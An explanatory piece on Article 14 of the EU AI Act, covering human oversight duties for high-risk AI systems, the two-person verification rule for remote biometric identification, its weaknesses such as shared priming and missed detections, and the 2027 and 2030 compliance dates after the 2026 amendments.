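Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and in one case it also requires a second human check. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An agent isn't high-risk under the Act just because it runs for a long time. Its classification depends mainly on what people use it for.

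For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

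The word "separately" requires some independence between the two people, but the rule does not bar the second from knowing the first one's decision. Both also start from the system's proposed match, which primes them both. If the match is wrong because two faces look alike, both people face the same difficult comparison. Two-person cockpit crews relying on a shared automated aid did no better than individuals, although applying that result to face matching is an inference.

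The rule also covers only matches that the system reports. If the system misses someone it should have recognised, the two people have no match to verify. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for them, so an organisation would have to seed false matches to find out how many they catch.

The requirement does not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, which includes biometrics, replacing 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the new date will fall under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
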